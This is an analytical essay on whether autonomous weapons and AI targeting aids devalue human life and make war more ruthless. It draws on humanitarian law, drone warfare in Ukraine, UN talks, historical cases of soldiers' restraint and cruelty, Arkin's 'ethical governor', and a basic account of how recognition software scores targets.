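# Whether removing human judgement from lethal force devalues human life and makes war more ruthless

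## What it means to remove human judgement from lethal force

Armed forces are giving machines a growing share of the work of finding and attacking targets. Some of these machines are autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets from sensor data without further human action. Others are AI decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets for a person to approve or reject. Critics say that machines lack the intuition, empathy and grasp of context that restrain killing, that leaving lethal decisions to them devalues human life, and that wars fought this way will be easier to start and harder to end. Defenders reply that human judgement in war is often cruel or mistaken. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who made the case for machines in 2005: "They don't get hungry. They're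 not afraid. They don't forget their orders."

### The targeting cycle

Military staffs divide an attack into steps called the targeting cycle. They find a possible target in video, intercepted signals or satellite pictures, then identify it, which may mean telling a tank from a tractor or a soldier from a farmer. They approve an attack if they judge it lawful and worth making. The last steps are the attack itself and an assessment of what it hit. A machine can take over any one of these steps and leave the rest to people, so "removing human judgement" covers several quite different arrangements.

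| Step | Remotely piloted drone | AI decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Crew watches the video | Software sifts the data | Sensors search an area |
| Identifying | Crew | Software proposes; a person may check | Software compares sensor data with a stored pattern |
| Approving | Crew or commander | A person accepts or rejects each proposal | No separate step: a person activates the weapon beforehand |
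| Attacking | Crew steers and fires | Any weapon, usually under human command | The weapon, with no further command |
| Assessing | Crew | People, sometimes with software | People, afterwards and by other means |

A remotely piloted drone puts its operator far from the target, but the operator can still decide whether to kill a particular person at a particular moment. Decision-support software also leaves approval to a person, although the value of that approval depends on how much time and information the person has.

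With an autonomous weapon, human judgement comes earlier. A commander chooses the area, the hours and the target profile, the pattern of sensor data the weapon will treat as a target. After that, as A News explains, the person operating the weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. The commander has therefore judged a class of possible attacks rather than any particular one.

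A sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a zone already meets the definition, even without artificial intelligence, and *Warfare* puts the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence in the same group. The entry uses the common terms for a person's role. A weapon with a person "in the loop" does nothing without that person, one with a person "on the loop" acts partly by itself while someone stands ready to intervene, and an "out of the loop" weapon selects and engages targets alone. The last two differ more in degree than in kind, because a commander can switch off a sentry gun but no one can watch and react as fast as it fires. Human control here therefore means a person's ability to understand, limit and stop a particular use of force, which requires more than approving it or having an off switch.

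### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Four of its rules matter most here, and one imaginary case can illustrate them all. In it, an army truck full of ammunition stops beside a clinic.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects, so an attacker may strike the truck but not the clinic. Proportionality forbids the attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so both the number of patients inside and the importance of the ammunition matter. The duty to take precautions requires the attacker to do what is feasible to spare civilians. This includes verifying the target, considering a smaller bomb or a later hour, and calling off the strike if an ambulance pulls up. A driver who climbs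 out with his hands raised is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, and the law forbids attacking anyone who has surrendered, been disabled by wounds, or been captured.

Several of these judgements depend on facts that change by the minute. Someone who activated a weapon an hour ago cannot have known about the ambulance. Either the machine must detect such changes and respond correctly, or the commander must confine it to places where they rarely occur. *Warfare* notes that it is controversial whether machines can meet the first condition. Guns that shoot down incoming missiles at sea nearly meet the second, which probably explains why they have drawn less protest than weapons that target people.

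### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Decision-support software is the more widespread of the two. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), armed forces around the world commonly use AI to help pick targets from masses of intelligence data. Common Dreams reports its use in recent wars, including Israel's war in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran that struck a school in Minab.

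The clearest evidence on weapons comes from Ukraine, where both armies fly drones with AI on board. Most of these are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, says that machine vision had until then been used at scale only in the last stage of an attack, when software locks on to a target that an operator has already chosen.

Much of the appeal of autonomous drones is that they can keep working when their radio link is jammed. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul* follows a Ukrainian crew near the village of Borysivka, where Russian jamming had defeated two ordinary drones. On the third attempt, the pilot flew a Bumblebee, made by a company run by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. He selected a building that sheltered a Russian drone team and pressed a button. The crew lost contact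 with the drone on the approach, but its software kept correcting course and speed, and it hit the building. The manufacturer claims that Bumblebees have flown more than 1,000 combat missions.

Automation goes even further in drones that intercept other drones. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed-destroyer drones undergo combat testing in Kharkiv region*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, described an interceptor that automates 95% of the process, from launch to the destruction of a Russian Shahed attack drone. He said the operator watches the incoming targets, selects one and gives the order, and the system does the rest. A human therefore still chooses the target, which is the part of the process that matters for this debate.

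The word "autonomous" is therefore a poor guide to whether a person makes the decision to attack. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) applies it to the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone that dozens of Ukrainian units fly. Yet in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers say that people still decide whether to attack.

Two episodes go further. The first is a Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, about two years before New Scientist reported it in June 2026. 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front, then switched to a mode in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked whatever it found, with no video and no link to any operator. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a few dead soldiers and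 a wrecked truck. The account comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, a drone manufacturer who supplied the technology but, according to Lrytas, did not attend the trial. No footage of the attacks exists, so if the account is right, no one can know whether those soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender. Ukraine did not adopt the system, and its rules still bar AI from the final step of an attack, according to defence companies.

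The second episode is the strike of 6 July 2026 on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officials and forensic investigators believe that the Russian Molniya drone responsible chose its final target on its own, and Meduza reports their reasons. The drones in the attack carried cameras but no antennas, and this drone's group of about six sent out no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside the drones that cost a few hundred dollars each. The one from Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that showed what it had been trained to recognise. They think an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and the software then looked for something like a propane tank. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian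 drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts think these are the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

All of this evidence comes from one side in the war. The American reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and their article does not show the wreckage of the one used in this strike. Still, the absence of any antenna is hard to explain if a pilot was steering, so the case is fairly good evidence that Russia has delegated the last choice of target. It is poor evidence that an operator would have spared these three people, because a person sent the drone to a petrol station in a city. The Insider reports that it then failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of the tanks.

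Ukraine has been running its own tests of AI target selection in Russian-annexed Crimea, and by late August no one had reported deaths from them. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked people on its own in 2020, but it did not include the details needed to prove this. Activists quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike independently have been used in select instances but not widely. For many individual attacks, the public does not know how much a person was involved. The difference may be a software setting, and wreckage seldom reveals that as readily as an unencrypted computer did in Zaporizhzhia.

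### Who wants binding rules, and who resists them

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a legally binding instrument by the end of 2026, and on 16 November he again urged governments to stop the spread of what he called "merciless weapons". Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, gives moral as well as legal reasons. "Machines cannot understand the value of human life," he said in a statement that Common Dreams reproduces, and he added that no one can hold an object to account. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV has also warned against giving autonomous machines power over life and death.

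The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects no one can adequately predict or control, and restrict the rest. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no method of war should be beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, holds a similar position. With Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026), it also warns of unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability.

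Russia, the United States and Israel led the resistance to negotiations on autonomous weapons, chiefly because they did not want a binding agreement, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). Governments on that side hold that existing humanitarian law is adequate. The United States offered a five-year process towards a non-binding text. China says that it favours a binding text "when conditions have matured", a position that a French analyst in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* calls calculated ambiguity. The disagreement extends to decision-support software. Common Dreams reports that in September 2026 American and Russian delegates pushed to weaken a requirement that humans review targets generated by AI.

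On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. A year earlier the committee had passed a resolution on these weapons by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The American position has hardened since December 2023, when the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which asked mainly for a report and for the views of states.

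That majority had little effect in Geneva, where the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met from 16 November. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block the rest. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed negotiations on a rulebook, but the conference did not agree to them. Early on 21 November, it instead gave a group of governmental experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and to recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding treaty was "still open", A News reports. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate such a treaty.

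### The claims to test

The diplomatic texts group several fears together. The Assembly's 2024 resolution, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), mentions an arms race, miscalculation and "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" in a single sentence. Six such claims need separate treatment, because proving one would not settle the others and some apply more to autonomous weapons than to decision support.

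1. Delegation wrongs the victim. This is the dignity objection, which holds that being killed on a machine's decision is a wrong even if the attack is accurate and lawful. Casualty figures cannot settle it. Its defenders have to name something that the victim of an autonomous weapon loses and the victim of an artillery shell does not.

2. Delegation removes restraint in combat. Records of soldiers who held their fire when the rules allowed them to shoot would support this, provided such cases are common enough to matter. It would fail if fear, anger and exhaustion cause more unlawful killing than mercy prevents, or if machines in comparable conditions harmed fewer civilians.

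3. Delegation dulls the people who order force. Two mechanisms could be at work: moral disengagement, the psychological processes by which people do harm without feeling that they have broken their own standards, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Experiments can look for both, though logs from real operations would be worth more. Reviewers who often and rightly reject the software's proposals would count against the claim, as would remote crews who feel the weight of what they do.

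4. Delegation makes war easier to start. The threshold for force is how much a government must stand to gain before it chooses to use force. If machines lower it, governments that risk fewer of their own soldiers should attack more often. The difficulty is that they may also send drones into fights that they would have joined anyway, and a drone strike that replaces an invasion is a point for the other side.

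5. Delegation speeds escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. War games can put AI systems and people in the same crisis and compare what they do. Real incidents in which automated responses outran the commanders would be stronger support. If the systems hold back as often as people do, or if commanders reliably keep the power to stop them, the claim weakens.

6. Delegation obstructs peace. The reasoning is that dead soldiers push leaders towards a settlement and destroyed machines do not, so a side that fights with machines can bear the war for longer. Wars in which one side loses few people should then last longer than otherwise similar wars. Evidence that leaders settle mainly over money, territory or the prospect of defeat would count against it, because machines do not make those pressures go away.

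## How soldiers' judgement restrains and worsens violence

Whether machines would remove restraint from combat depends first on how much restraint soldiers provide. People who think soldiers provide a great deal usually point to four abilities. A soldier may recognise an enemy as a fellow human and not want to shoot. He may guess from the context what a stranger is about to do, or find a way to deal with the stranger without force. He may also refuse an order, which restrains his commanders as well as himself.

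### Enemies whom soldiers chose not to shoot

The political philosopher Michael Walzer collected five stories of mercy in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and called them the "naked soldier" cases. In 1917 the poet Wilfred Owen and his men saw a lone German running towards them, head down and arms stretched out in front, and nobody fired because he looked too funny. Through his telescopic sight, Robert Graves, a British officer in the same war, saw a German taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. In Spain, George Orwell spared a man running along the top of a trench and holding up his trousers, because he was "visibly a fellow-creature". Raleigh Trevelyan, at Anzio in the Second World War, told one of his men just to scare off a German strolling about in the sunrise. Emilio Lussu, an Italian lieutenant, took aim at an Austrian officer, watched him light a cigarette, wanted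 one himself, and did not fire.

The law allowed all of these men to shoot, except perhaps the men in Owen's account, because the German they saw may have been trying to surrender. Walzer also thinks that killing would have been permissible, because soldiers belong to a class of people whom their states have trained and armed to fight, and a soldier still belongs to that class while he is bathing. He treats the refusals as acts of kindness, in which soldiers did less than the rules permitted. So a machine that obeyed the law perfectly would have fired in at least four of the five cases. Proof that a machine could follow the law would therefore not answer all of the critics' claim.

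The stories are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Orwell wrote that such things occur all the time in wars, but Walzer says he does not know what evidence Orwell had. All five witnesses were also writers, who tend to notice such moments and record them, while a sniper who shot a bather had less reason to tell anyone. The enemy did not always live, either. Graves handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the man in the bath. At Anzio, another sergeant complained that the German's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. If he was right, Trevelyan's kindness may have put his own men in danger.

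### A child with a radio

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes a harder case in *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 he was with a small team on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six came up from a village with some goats. She walked slowly around the soldiers, looking at them. They heard a noise that they later took to be a radio's chirp, and understood that she had been scouting for the Taliban. Fighters arrived soon after she left, and the gunfight forced the team to withdraw.

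When the soldiers later discussed what to do if this happened again, nobody suggested shooting the child. Yet Scharre considers her a lawful target under the laws of war, because she was taking part in the fighting and those laws set no minimum age for targets. He concludes that a robot built to obey them would have killed her.

That conclusion is questionable for two reasons. The ICRC holds that attackers should not kill someone they could safely capture, although some military lawyers deny that the law requires this. Engineers could also program a machine not to attack children, if it could recognise them. But someone would have to think of that rule beforehand, whereas Scharre's team did not need one. Programmers can write exceptions only for situations they foresee, and wars regularly produce unforeseen ones.

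In a second incident in the book, Scharre had to guess from context whether a man was a threat. He was watching the man through his rifle scope and suspected him of reporting the team's position by radio. Then the man began to sing, which few lists of hostile or harmless behaviour would include. A spy would be unlikely to sing his report, and Scharre realised that he was looking at a goatherd with his animals.

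In both incidents, a disciplined team had time to watch and was not under fire when it made its decision. The incidents don't show how many goatherds or children other soldiers have shot by mistake. The girl's case also shows that restraint can endanger soldiers, since her report led to an attack on the men who had let her go.

### The false alarm of 1983

Defenders of human judgement often cite Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov's instructions were to pass such a warning up the chain of command, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

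Petrov later gave several reasons. He expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and the ground radars had not confirmed anything. The first reason is the most interesting for a comparison with machines, because he used his knowledge of an attacker's purposes to reject the sensor readings. A programmer could write that reasoning into a warning system today, but largely because Petrov's case has made it famous.

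No one knows whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as popular accounts say he did. He had no power to launch missiles. His warning would have gone to senior officers and then to the political leadership, who might also have waited for the radars. Petrov put the chance that the attack was real at about even, so his decision was partly a gamble. He said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. He doubted that they would have done the same, so the safeguard may have depended on who was on duty that night.

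### Did most riflemen refuse to fire?

If most soldiers were reluctant to kill, replacing them would remove a major restraint on violence. The usual evidence for this reluctance comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he claimed that, on average, no more than 15% of the riflemen in an action fired at the enemy, and about 25% in the most aggressive companies. He said he based this on group interviews with around 400 infantry companies shortly after they had fought. He attributed it partly to fear and isolation, but also thought American men had been raised with so strong a prohibition on killing that many could not break it in battle.

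Dave Grossman, a former Army officer who taught psychology at West Point, built a general theory on Marshall's figures in *On Killing* (1995). He argued that most people have an inborn resistance to killing others and that armies learned to overcome it by training. Recruits practised on man-shaped targets that popped up and fell when hit, instead of round bullseyes, until shooting became a reflex. By his account, the share of men who fired rose to 55% in Korea and to more than 90% in Vietnam. He also cited some 27,500 muskets that Union troops gathered from the Gettysburg battlefield in 1863. About 24,000 were still loaded, and half of those held more than one charge. Grossman inferred that many soldiers had kept loading their muskets to avoid firing them.

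The evidence for this theory is unreliable. The historian Roger Spiller went through Marshall's papers and reported in 1988 that he found no sign that Marshall had ever collected statistics on who fired. John Westover, an officer who accompanied Marshall to many interviews in Europe, could not recall him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Marshall also gave different totals for the number of companies he had interviewed. Spiller calculated that, at the pace Marshall described, 400 interviews would have taken him until late 1946, more than a year after the war ended. Spiller concluded that the systematic data behind the ratio seemed to be invented.

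Other evidence weakens the claim. Robert Engen, a Canadian historian, studied questionnaires that more than 150 Canadian infantry officers completed during the war. The officers showed little concern about men who would not shoot, and several complained that their men fired too much. The muskets at Gettysburg also have a simpler explanation. Many came from men who had fallen or fled with a loaded weapon, and in the noise of battle a soldier could easily miss a misfire and load another round on top of the first. The rise to 55% in Korea also comes from Marshall's own work, so it is not independent support for his starting figure.

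None of this proves that soldiers kill readily. Some hold their fire because they are frightened, cannot see a target, fear giving away their position or do not want to kill, and nobody has separated these motives well enough to say how common the last one is. Walzer accepted Marshall's figures in 1977, but he noted that his own five witnesses had all fired at some point. Their accounts still show what soldiers sometimes do, even without Marshall's statistics.

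Salinas (2024), a US Army officer who led troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, argues in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* that fear and exhaustion can restrain violence even without mercy. He points out that attacks stall and units surrender long before they have lost the physical means to fight. Soldiers freeze, need sleep, and stop to evacuate their wounded. Machines, he argues, would drive past the wrecks of other machines until they ran out of fuel or reached the limits of their programming. He doesn't measure how many lives these human limits save, and they could also increase deaths, since a stalled attack may turn into a long and bloody siege. His argument does not depend on Marshall, because a soldier who cowers in a ditch limits the killing whatever he feels about the enemy.

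### Arkin's machine without fear

Fear also makes soldiers shoot sooner. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts from this point in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), where he made the fullest case for machines. A soldier who sees a figure with something in its hand may have a second to decide, and if he waits he may die. A robot has no life to protect, so it could wait until the figure fired, and its owner would lose only a machine. The robot also would not take revenge for a dead friend, as a soldier might.

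Arkin adds that machines might combine reports from more sensors than a person can follow. They would also avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit ambiguous facts to the threat they already expect. His example is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them. Unlike Petrov, whose knowledge of context led him to distrust a faulty machine, the crew misread a working one because of what they believed.

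To turn these advantages into lawful conduct, Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that sits between a robot's decision to fire and its weapon. The governor first checks a proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks it if it breaks any of them. It then requires that at least one of the robot's instructions positively calls for force. If an attack passes both checks, the software searches for the weapon and aiming point that would achieve the attack's aim with the least expected harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if that harm is still excessive. A separate component imitates guilt by progressively taking weapons out of use for the rest of the mission when an attack does more damage than predicted.

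Arkin asks only that such a robot break the law less often than soldiers do in the same circumstances. He would begin with narrow missions, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, with robots working alongside troops. He has supported a moratorium on fielding these robots until they meet this standard.

Some opponents concede part of this. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a group of scholars that campaigns against autonomous weapons. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on its website, accepts that smoke, shadows and incoming fire limit a human's ability to tell civilians from fighters. It also accepts that a robot able to recognise an armed person would probably endanger fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the roof. But it adds that the comparison changes if the alternative is a remotely controlled robot, because its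 operator is equally safe and can still decide whether to fire.

### What American troops in Iraq told the Army

Arkin relied heavily on a survey of American troops in Iraq for evidence that real soldiers set a low standard. The Army Surgeon General's office sent a fourth Mental Health Advisory Team there in 2006, mainly to study stress, suicide and medical care. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006) presents the team's findings. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines anonymously between 28 August and 3 October. It also interviewed commanders and held focus groups, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. The questionnaire included questions about battlefield ethics for the first time.

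The answers on civilians appear in a statement by Human Rights First, an American campaign group. The answers on torture come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* and the Sun Journal.

| Statement | Soldiers who agreed | Marines who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| All non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
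| Torture should be allowed to save the life of a fellow soldier or Marine | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to gather important information about insurgents | 36% | 39% |

About a third of the troops surveyed had insulted or cursed at civilians. Gale Pollock, the acting Surgeon General, said that 10% had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property unnecessarily. HuffPost reported that only a little more than half of the soldiers, and fewer than half of the Marines, would have reported a member of their unit for killing or wounding an innocent civilian. That reluctance matters because human control relies partly on soldiers to police one another.

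Pollock told reporters that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants, according to *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007). The link with anger is the result most relevant to Arkin's theory, and it fits his view that emotion drives abuse, but it is only a correlation. Men who had seen the worst fighting may have been angrier and also more often among civilians they suspected.

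The survey has further limits that are easy to miss in Arkin's argument. Officials chose the units with the most exposure to combat, so the percentages do not describe American troops in general. People may conceal abuse even on an anonymous form, so the true figures may be higher. Soldiers who did not agree that all civilians deserve respect may have given a neutral answer rather than rejected the idea. The questions about respondents' own conduct covered insults, blows and damaged property, but not unlawful killing. MHAT IV is good evidence that hard fighting is associated with contempt for civilians, but it does not provide the rate of unlawful killing that a robot would have to improve on.

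### Drone operators in Kherson

The abuses in Iraq mostly broke the Army's rules, but in southern Ukraine, UN investigators found soldiers who were carrying out a policy. Starting in July 2024, Russian drone crews on the left bank of the Dnipro attacked civilians in and around the city of Kherson, on the opposite bank. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, covers the first ten months of these attacks. The investigators interviewed 91 people from the affected areas and examined more than 300 videos, matching 124 of them to exact locations. Most of the drones were small commercial models that the crews had altered to drop explosives. A live camera let the operator follow a person, aim, and choose when to release the explosive.

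According to official figures, almost 150 people had been killed by May 2025 and hundreds more injured. Some operators waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive, which probably made the blast deadlier. One drone followed a 23-year-old woman as she cycled into Kherson, then injured her leg. A Russian Telegram channel posted the video with a comment that rescuers could not approach her, followed by a smiley face. In the village of Veletenske, a drone set fire to an ambulance that had come for a wounded woman. A nurse escaped, but the driver burned inside.

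The investigators concluded that the attacks were war crimes and that the killings amounted to murder as a crime against humanity, committed under a coordinated state policy. In a second report, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) extended the finding to three regions and more than 300 kilometres of the river and its gulf. The units responsible served under a centralised command, and local authorities now counted more than 200 dead and 2,000 injured. The commission also found that the attacks were meant to drive civilians out and so amounted to the crime of forcible transfer. Pitsuriak and Kovalenko (2026), who covered a briefing by the commission's chair, reported in *UN* that casualties from drones near the front had risen again by September 2026.

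Russia denies that it targets civilians. It did not answer the commission's 35 written requests, and the investigators could not get the access they needed to check Russian allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks. The account is therefore one-sided, but the evidence on the central point does not depend on Ukrainian witnesses. The attackers' own cameras recorded the videos, and channels linked to their units published them, so anyone can see how clearly the operators saw their victims. Human Rights Watch studied the attacks separately and also found that they were deliberate. Its *Russia Uses Drones to Target Civilians in Alarming Development* (2025) adds that such strikes accounted for 70% of the civilian casualties that UN monitors recorded in Kherson.

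These operators had nearly everything that advocates of human control ask for. They saw each person in real time, and they could wait or call off the attack until the last moment. They used their understanding of context to find people to attack. One woman told the commission that she had stopped hanging out her laundry because it would show the operators that people lived in her house. Although distance did not hide the victims from the operators, it may have made it easier for them to ignore what they were doing, which would be a form of moral disengagement.

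The Kherson case also counts against Arkin's expectation that restraint will improve when the person or machine that fires no longer fears for its life. A cyclist posed no danger to a pilot across the river, so removing fear was not enough to produce restraint. However, the channels chose videos that would frighten people, and an operator who spared someone had nothing to post, so the case does not show how most drone pilots behave.

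### Refusing an order

The texts on those Telegram channels read almost like instructions for a machine. They marked a "red zone" on a map of Kherson, about 45 square kilometres in some posts, and declared any vehicle inside it a target. A government with that policy could give autonomous weapons the same boundaries and target profile, and would no longer need pilots willing to chase ambulances. Salinas argues more generally that such weapons would not disobey orders or give way to humanitarian feeling. He expects them to appeal to anyone planning a genocide, and to authoritarian governments that fear their troops will not fire on a crowd.

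How much protection is lost by removing human judgement depends on how often soldiers refuse to kill, and the historical record is mixed. During the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter between American soldiers and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked. He got about a dozen people out, and his protests helped to stop the killing. By then the soldiers had killed several hundred people, and only a few infantrymen had refused to take part. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and his army went in without him. Refusal achieved more in Moscow in August 1991, when an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards.

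*Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning's history of a German police battalion in occupied Poland, describes a massacre in which few men refused to kill, even though refusing carried little risk. In July 1942 the battalion's commander told his roughly 500 men that they were to shoot the Jews of Józefów, and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen accepted. Others dropped out once the shooting had begun, and Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads avoided killing in the end. The rest were enough to finish the massacre, and shot some 1,500 people.

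But counting refusals probably understates their effect, because a leader who suspects that his troops will not fire on a crowd may never give the order. Refusal also works best when the people refusing are hard to replace, as the KGB's specialists were. Autonomous weapons would shift the power to refuse to the people who program, maintain and launch them. Those people could still refuse, but a ruler would have fewer of them to persuade, and most of them would be far from the victims.

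Arkin replies that a machine can refuse too. His governor software would block an unlawful attack whoever ordered it, whereas a soldier needs courage to refuse. This is a fair reply when an army wants to obey the law and fears that its own troops will sometimes break it. It fails when a government wants to commit the crime, because that government would write the list of prohibitions or leave the software out. Even Arkin's design lets a human override the governor and authorise a blocked attack, provided that person accepts responsibility for it.

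Disobedience can therefore harm civilians or protect them. In Iraq it usually meant breaking rules that protected civilians, and machines that followed those rules might have done less harm. In Kherson a pilot would have had to disobey orders to protect them. Whether obedient machines would make war crueller depends on whether an army's orders are crueller than its soldiers. ICRAC's essay grants that history is full of human folly in war, but argues that people can always say "Enough", whereas machines might go on killing after the people on both sides had lost any reason to fight.

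### Comparing machines with soldiers

Arkin's comparison is also uneven. The survey recorded some of the worst attitudes of real soldiers, while the robot is a design that he tested in computer simulations. The governor relies on the robot's sensors to apply its prohibitions. If the robot misclassifies a man with raised hands as a rifleman taking aim, every check may permit it to fire. Arkin's whole argument therefore depends on machines being able to recognise surrender and wounds. He accepts this and makes his claim conditional on better technology, but armies are already using simpler weapons. The drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia carried software for recognising targets, and investigators have not reported finding anything like a governor on it.

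Someone would also have to decide whether a robot should wait before firing. Robots cost money, and a commander may not want to lose one by letting the enemy shoot first. If the robot is clearing a building with infantry behind it, waiting puts the soldiers at risk, which creates the same pressure to fire early that soldiers face without robots. Arkin's robot is safe for civilians only if its owners are prepared to lose robots and sometimes to accept danger to their own troops.

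A better comparison would include people working under better conditions. The survey linked abuse to anger and long tours, and an army can shorten tours, rest its units and punish abuse without automating anything. It can also use remotely controlled robots, whose operators have no need to shoot in self-defence. A fair test would give the same mission and information to well-rested soldiers, remote operators and an autonomous weapon, and count the unlawful attacks by each. It would have to include people who surrender, children who carry radios and goatherds who sing. No army appears to have published results from such a test, so neither Arkin's prediction nor the opposite one, that soldiers would do better, has been tested.

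## What a machine can tell about the person it may attack

Much of the dispute between Arkin and his critics is about what a machine can recognise. Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons rely on similar recognition software, but an error that puts a wrong label on an analyst's screen in a decision-support system can start an attack in an autonomous weapon. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another.

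### From sensor data to a target

A camera records a scene as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. An infrared sensor does the same for heat, and radar records the echoes of radio waves. The software that interprets these numbers is usually a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable values. Engineers train it on examples with labels such as "tank" or "truck". After each error, the training procedure adjusts the values slightly so that later answers come closer to the labels.

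The number of training examples varies widely. *SAMChat* (2025) describes a model that learned to spot surface-to-air missile sites from 101 satellite images of such sites and 200 of homes, industry and countryside. Another AI model wrote the captions for the missile sites, so any mistakes in those captions became part of the training. One algorithm in Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI targeting programme, might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme.

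Once trained, the network draws a box around each object it finds and computes a raw score for every class it has learned. A common final step converts the raw scores, written z, into confidence scores that add up to one:

confidence in class i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

If the raw scores are 4 for a tank and 1 each for a truck and a car, the software reports a tank with a confidence of 0.91. The confidences add up to one even when the object is none of the three, so the software may report a combine harvester as a tank with high confidence. Early Maven algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses.

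Someone also has to set a threshold, say 0.8, below which the software ignores a detection. With a lower threshold, the software finds more real targets but raises more false alarms. In video, it must then link detections from one frame to the next. Manson told Hendrix in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that Maven's first detections flickered on and off because the software found an object in one frame and missed it in another. Even the marker on the screen mattered, because a solid blob, unlike a box, could hide whatever a person was carrying on his shoulder.

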